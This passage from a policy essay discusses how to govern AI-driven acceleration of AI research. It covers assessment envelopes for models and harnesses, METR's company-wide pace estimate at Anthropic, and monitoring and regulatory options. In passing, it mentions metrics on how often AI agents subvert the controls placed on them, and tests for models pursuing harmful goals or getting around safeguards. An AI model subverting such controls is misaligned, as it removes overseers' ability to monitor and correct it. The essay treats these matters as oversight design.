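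A limit on pace therefore has to apply to all of a company's models combined. If the total computation that agents use for capabilities research were capped, work moved from Astra to an older model would still count toward the cap.

### The model with its harness

GPT-5's success rate on a set of machine-learning tasks more than tripled in a different harness, so a safety result for "GPT-5" is hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used. Assessing the model and harness as one system comes closer to testing what people will run.

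Assessing every system is difficult because there are so many. A company with five models, eight harnesses and four levels of access to internal tools has 160 combinations. If engineers change one harness in a week, they change 20 of them. No evaluation team could repeat a careful assessment at that rate, and Anthropic found even a three-month cycle too rushed for one model at a time.

Evaluators could instead assess an envelope, a set of limits within which engineers may change the system freely. They would test the most demanding arrangement the company intends to allow. The approved limits might be 500 agents working together, 50 million tokens per task, permission to start training runs that use up to 1% of the cluster, and no permission to edit evaluations. Engineers could then rewrite prompts, add memory or improve the search tool without asking for approval. An increase to 2,000 agents,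 or access to the evaluation pipeline, would need a new assessment. Evaluators might then receive a few requests a year instead of 20 changed systems a week.

An envelope works only if every arrangement inside it is no riskier than the one the evaluators tested. That is usually a fair assumption for numbers of agents and amounts of computation, but it is wrong for safeguards. If engineers remove an agent that reviews the others, the system becomes smaller but probably more dangerous. So besides maximums for agents and computation, the envelope needs minimum safeguards, such as a person's approval for any large job and complete logs of what each agent did.

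This approach can also miss gains from good engineering. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games would not normally appear on a list of limits, so the company would still need to rerun a fixed set of tasks regularly.

Even a complete assessment of a system would not show how fast the company's research is going. A company could give the same approved system to ten researchers or to a thousand, and the pace of progress might double only with the thousand.

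### The company's research process

A company-wide assessment covers released and unreleased models, every harness, and how people use them. METR did something close to this at Anthropic. Its researchers worked with internal data and staff interviews for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

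METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this. It attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. People still controlled the research and mostly used the models as assistants.

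Including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in a system card for one of its Haiku models, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the trend was unchanged except for a single jump at Mythos. Including the unreleased models weakens that argument.

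For a threshold that concerns the pace of progress, this is the natural place to look. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She also worked backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the speed-up that researchers must be getting:

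1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation. If only algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3, because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows as before, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that figure, or about 4 to 9 times.
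3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the higher pace, keeping it up takes still more labour, so she raises her estimate to about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number. Those who used its most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

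The match is less reassuring than it looks. The figure of 12 comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. Staff may have been estimating how long last week's work would have taken by hand, which Redwood Research distinguishes from working faster at everything. Under Redwood's formula, which leaves out the third of Cotra's steps, a labour speed-up of about 4.7 times would be enough to produce the pace METR measured. A speed-up of 12 times across the whole company would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast, just above the top of METR's interval. The published numbers are consistent both with the extra labour going into harder discoveries, as Cotra expects, and with staff overestimating their gains.

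It is hard to determine from any company-wide assessment what caused an acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has an estimate of the acceleration but very little evidence for judging how much of it AI caused, let alone how much came from tooling.

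Self-reporting can mislead even when every statement is true. In its public August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration suggested by its leading indicators at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the factor was so close to 2, and METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

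However, a company-wide rule can require action before anyone has established why research sped up. Suppose a safety team takes four months to test and set up monitoring for each generation of models, and the interval between generations falls from eight months to four. The team now has no slack, whether AI, hiring or new processors caused the change. The cause matters more for predicting what happens next. If agents are speeding up the research that produces better agents, the pace could keep rising, whereas one large purchase of processors might raise it only once. A company could start extra monitoring based on pace alone and keep its most expensive measures for acceleration that AI is causing.

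#### Company-wide metrics

Several proposals would make this kind of assessment less dependent on one index and a poll. Chan and colleagues, in work for GovAI, suggest that companies track how they divide research spending between staff and capital such as processors, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert the controls placed on them. Companies can measure all three without deciding which model or harness produced a gain.

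These metrics would respond differently to a better harness. Researchers might move from writing code to reviewing it within weeks, and a record of their time would show the shift. Capital's share of spending is harder to interpret because it can change without any automation. If a company spends $300 million on staff and $700 million on processors, capital accounts for 70% of the total, and a 20% rise in the price of processors would increase that to about 74%. The number of subversion incidents could grow because agents are behaving worse, because there are more agents or because monitoring has improved. A single metric could easily mislead, but a fall in coding time together with a rise in experiments per researcher would be much harder to explain without automation.

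Toner and colleagues, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also call for indicators of automated AI research. They warn that new data may not settle the argument, because people with different ideas about how research works can interpret the same data in opposite ways. METR had a similar problem with the redacted evidence. Before the next figures arrive, it would help if a company and its critics agreed on which results would count as a doubling.

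#### Regulating the developer

Governments could also regulate the company as a whole. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it instead of to individual models. A law might apply once a company's spending on AI research passes a certain amount, rather than when one training run uses a certain amount of computation. The company's duties could then cover its security, its internal use of unreleased models and the access it gives to agents.

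Spending is an imperfect guide to danger. A small firm can download an open-weight model and build a good harness for it, and one automated harness search in 2026 had a budget of $20. A rule that covers only big spenders could therefore miss a firm whose model helps somebody make a weapon. Spending is a better guide for AI research, because speeding up progress at the frontier takes many expensive experiments. A company that spends little is unlikely to double the pace of progress, however good its harness is, so entity-based rules suit this threshold better than most of the others.

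They also need someone inside the company to take responsibility for the company as a whole. Anthropic's share filing describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up most of the board. The seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Trustees or directors could act on a company-wide finding, whereas a team that approves one model has no obvious authority over how other teams use their processors.

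### A fixed period of time

A review every three or six months happens whether or not anyone notices a particular change. A schedule is also easy to enforce, because outsiders can see whether a report came out on time, but not whether an engineer decided that a change was too small to mention.

Periodic reviews are slow to detect faster progress, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose an index of model capability normally rises 15 points a year, with individual models typically landing about 2 points above or below the trend, and the pace then doubles to 30 points a year. If a company finishes four models at even intervals over three months, the standard error of the estimated pace is about 11 points a year. The increase of 15 is only 1.4 times that, so it could easily be chance. If the four models are spread over six months, the standard error falls to about 5 and the increase is clear.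 Assessing the company every month would not avoid this wait, because it would have too few new models to compare.

An improvement in tooling takes longer to affect such an index. Researchers have to use the new harness, make discoveries with it, apply them in a training run and test the finished model. By then they may have been working faster for months. According to Zinner, Anthropic describes much of its evidence as coming from "lagging indicators".

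A careful estimate can also go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, only about six weeks before the estimate of 1.9. Part of the difference comes from which models each estimate counted, so the pace may not have changed much in those weeks. Still, a company on a six-month schedule might have kept using the earlier figure well into the following year.

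Basing the assessment on a forecast, as Anthropic did in November, avoids the delay, but a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share, and Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the models, the expected acceleration or the date.

A company could give its forecast to an outside evaluator in confidence and let the evaluator publish it with the result once the period is over. If the company had predicted 1.6 and the result was 2.1, it would have to allow for a larger error next time. Competitors would learn nothing about the company's methods, and they would see the numbers only after the models already existed.

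The choice of baseline matters as much as the length of the period. If the pace doubles in 2026 and stays there in 2027, comparing each year with the year before gives a factor of 2 and then a factor of 1, even though the pace in 2027 is still twice that of 2025. The July wording of Anthropic's threshold avoids this problem by using a baseline from before AI contributed significantly. METR's estimate uses the pace before October 2025 as its baseline. AI may already have been helping somewhat by then, in which case the comparison would understate its effect. But Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, and a baseline from before that speed-up would credit AI with it.

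### Policies about pace

Anthropic has begun to treat the speed of research as a policy question separate from the safety of each model. In a roadmap of 19 October, the company acknowledged that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It aims to publish a framework on pace by 15 January 2027, and will explain why if it decides not to. By 15 December 2026, it also aims to propose how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including their funding, access and independence.

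Anthropic could keep these promises to publish without slowing down. Co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a further report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress inside the company, including where the company stands against its own policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

The pace framework will have to specify which models it counts. If it counts only those Anthropic has released, the company could look slower by keeping its best models to itself. Counting internal models as well would require some way for outsiders to confirm that none are missing.

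OpenAI proposed shared thresholds for frontier companies in late 2026. Companies have good reason to want them, since one that slows down alone may lose its position to rivals. The same difficulty arises with the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

Companies can share a threshold only if they use the same measurement. OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays can't be converted into Anthropic's automation index, because putting more subagents on the same job would raise the ratio but might not change the index.

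Companies could instead submit all their frontier models, released or not, to the same hidden tests and compare how fast their scores improve. This would reveal less than a full account of their research. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that details of what drives the speed-up could become a road map for competitors, yet Anthropic allowed METR to publish the rate itself.

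A rate of improvement can mislead when companies start from different levels of capability, because a company that is two years behind can improve very quickly by copying what the leaders have published, with hardly any help from AI. A shared threshold would therefore have to depend on how capable a company's models are as well as how fast they are improving. METR's assessment also covers only improvement on well-specified tasks, so a company could get faster or slower at forming research ideas without a clear change in the index.

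### Combining a system check with a measure of pace

The most practical combination is a check on each system and a regular measure of the whole company's research pace. The company would assess a model and its harness before serious internal use, and again whenever engineers wanted to go beyond the approved limits. Every three months it would estimate its research pace, including work with unreleased models. The latest estimate would determine how demanding the system check is.

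An invented version might look like this:

| Pace compared with a fixed baseline | Requirements for a new or expanded system |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 times | Test the model in the harness researchers will use, and set limits on agents and permissions |
| From 1.5 to 2 times | Also monitor all agents, and have someone outside the engineering team approve new permissions |
| Above 2 times | Also obtain an outside evaluator's agreement, and cap the computation that agents use for capabilities research across all models |

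The system check and the measure of research pace work at different speeds. If engineers want to let agents start jobs on the main training cluster, the system check applies before they switch the permission on, which is sooner than any measure of pace could respond. A long series of small improvements within the approved limits might never trigger the system check, but it would eventually show up in the pace of research. A cap across all models addresses the substitution that OpenAI saw in August.

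METR's estimate could fall in either of two rows, depending on how such a rule is worded. The central figure of 1.9 is in the middle row, and the bottom of the confidence interval, 1.5, only just reaches that row, but the top, 2.8, is in the last row. If the company has to show that it is below a limit, the upper figure should count and the strictest requirements apply. If a regulator has to show that the company is above the limit, the lower figure counts. A reasonable compromise would be to base the requirements on the central estimate and use the upper figure to decide when an outside review is needed. The rule would also have to state what happens when the company expects to cross a limit soon, since Anthropic's November determination would put it in the last row, while the central estimate would not.

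This division suits the measures Anthropic already plans for the threshold. Zinner describes Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal of recording critical AI development activity and using AI to look for threats from people and AI systems inside the company. That measure covers the whole company, so it makes sense for a finding about pace to trigger it. Anthropic also plans systematic assessments of whether its models are pursuing harmful goals, and better tests for ways around its safeguards. Evaluators have to do that work on particular models.

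Under this arrangement, the two November documents would have led to one set of actions. Anthropic could still have reported that Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing its staff. The next day's determination about the company would have tightened the requirements for every model its researchers used, including Mythos 5.2 and older models that had passed under looser requirements.

The arrangement's main weakness is that the company would still supply most of the data. It could leave an internal model out of the index, change the benchmark or describe a large increase in permissions as routine. Outside evaluators would need access to the list of training runs, the job scheduler's records and the permission settings, which are harder to present selectively than a written summary. They would also need to be independent. METR takes no payment for its work, but it accepts free access and tokens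 from the companies it evaluates, according to KSL. Its access at Anthropic allowed it to produce an estimate that was not in the company's public report, but Anthropic still decided how much of the evidence everyone else could see.
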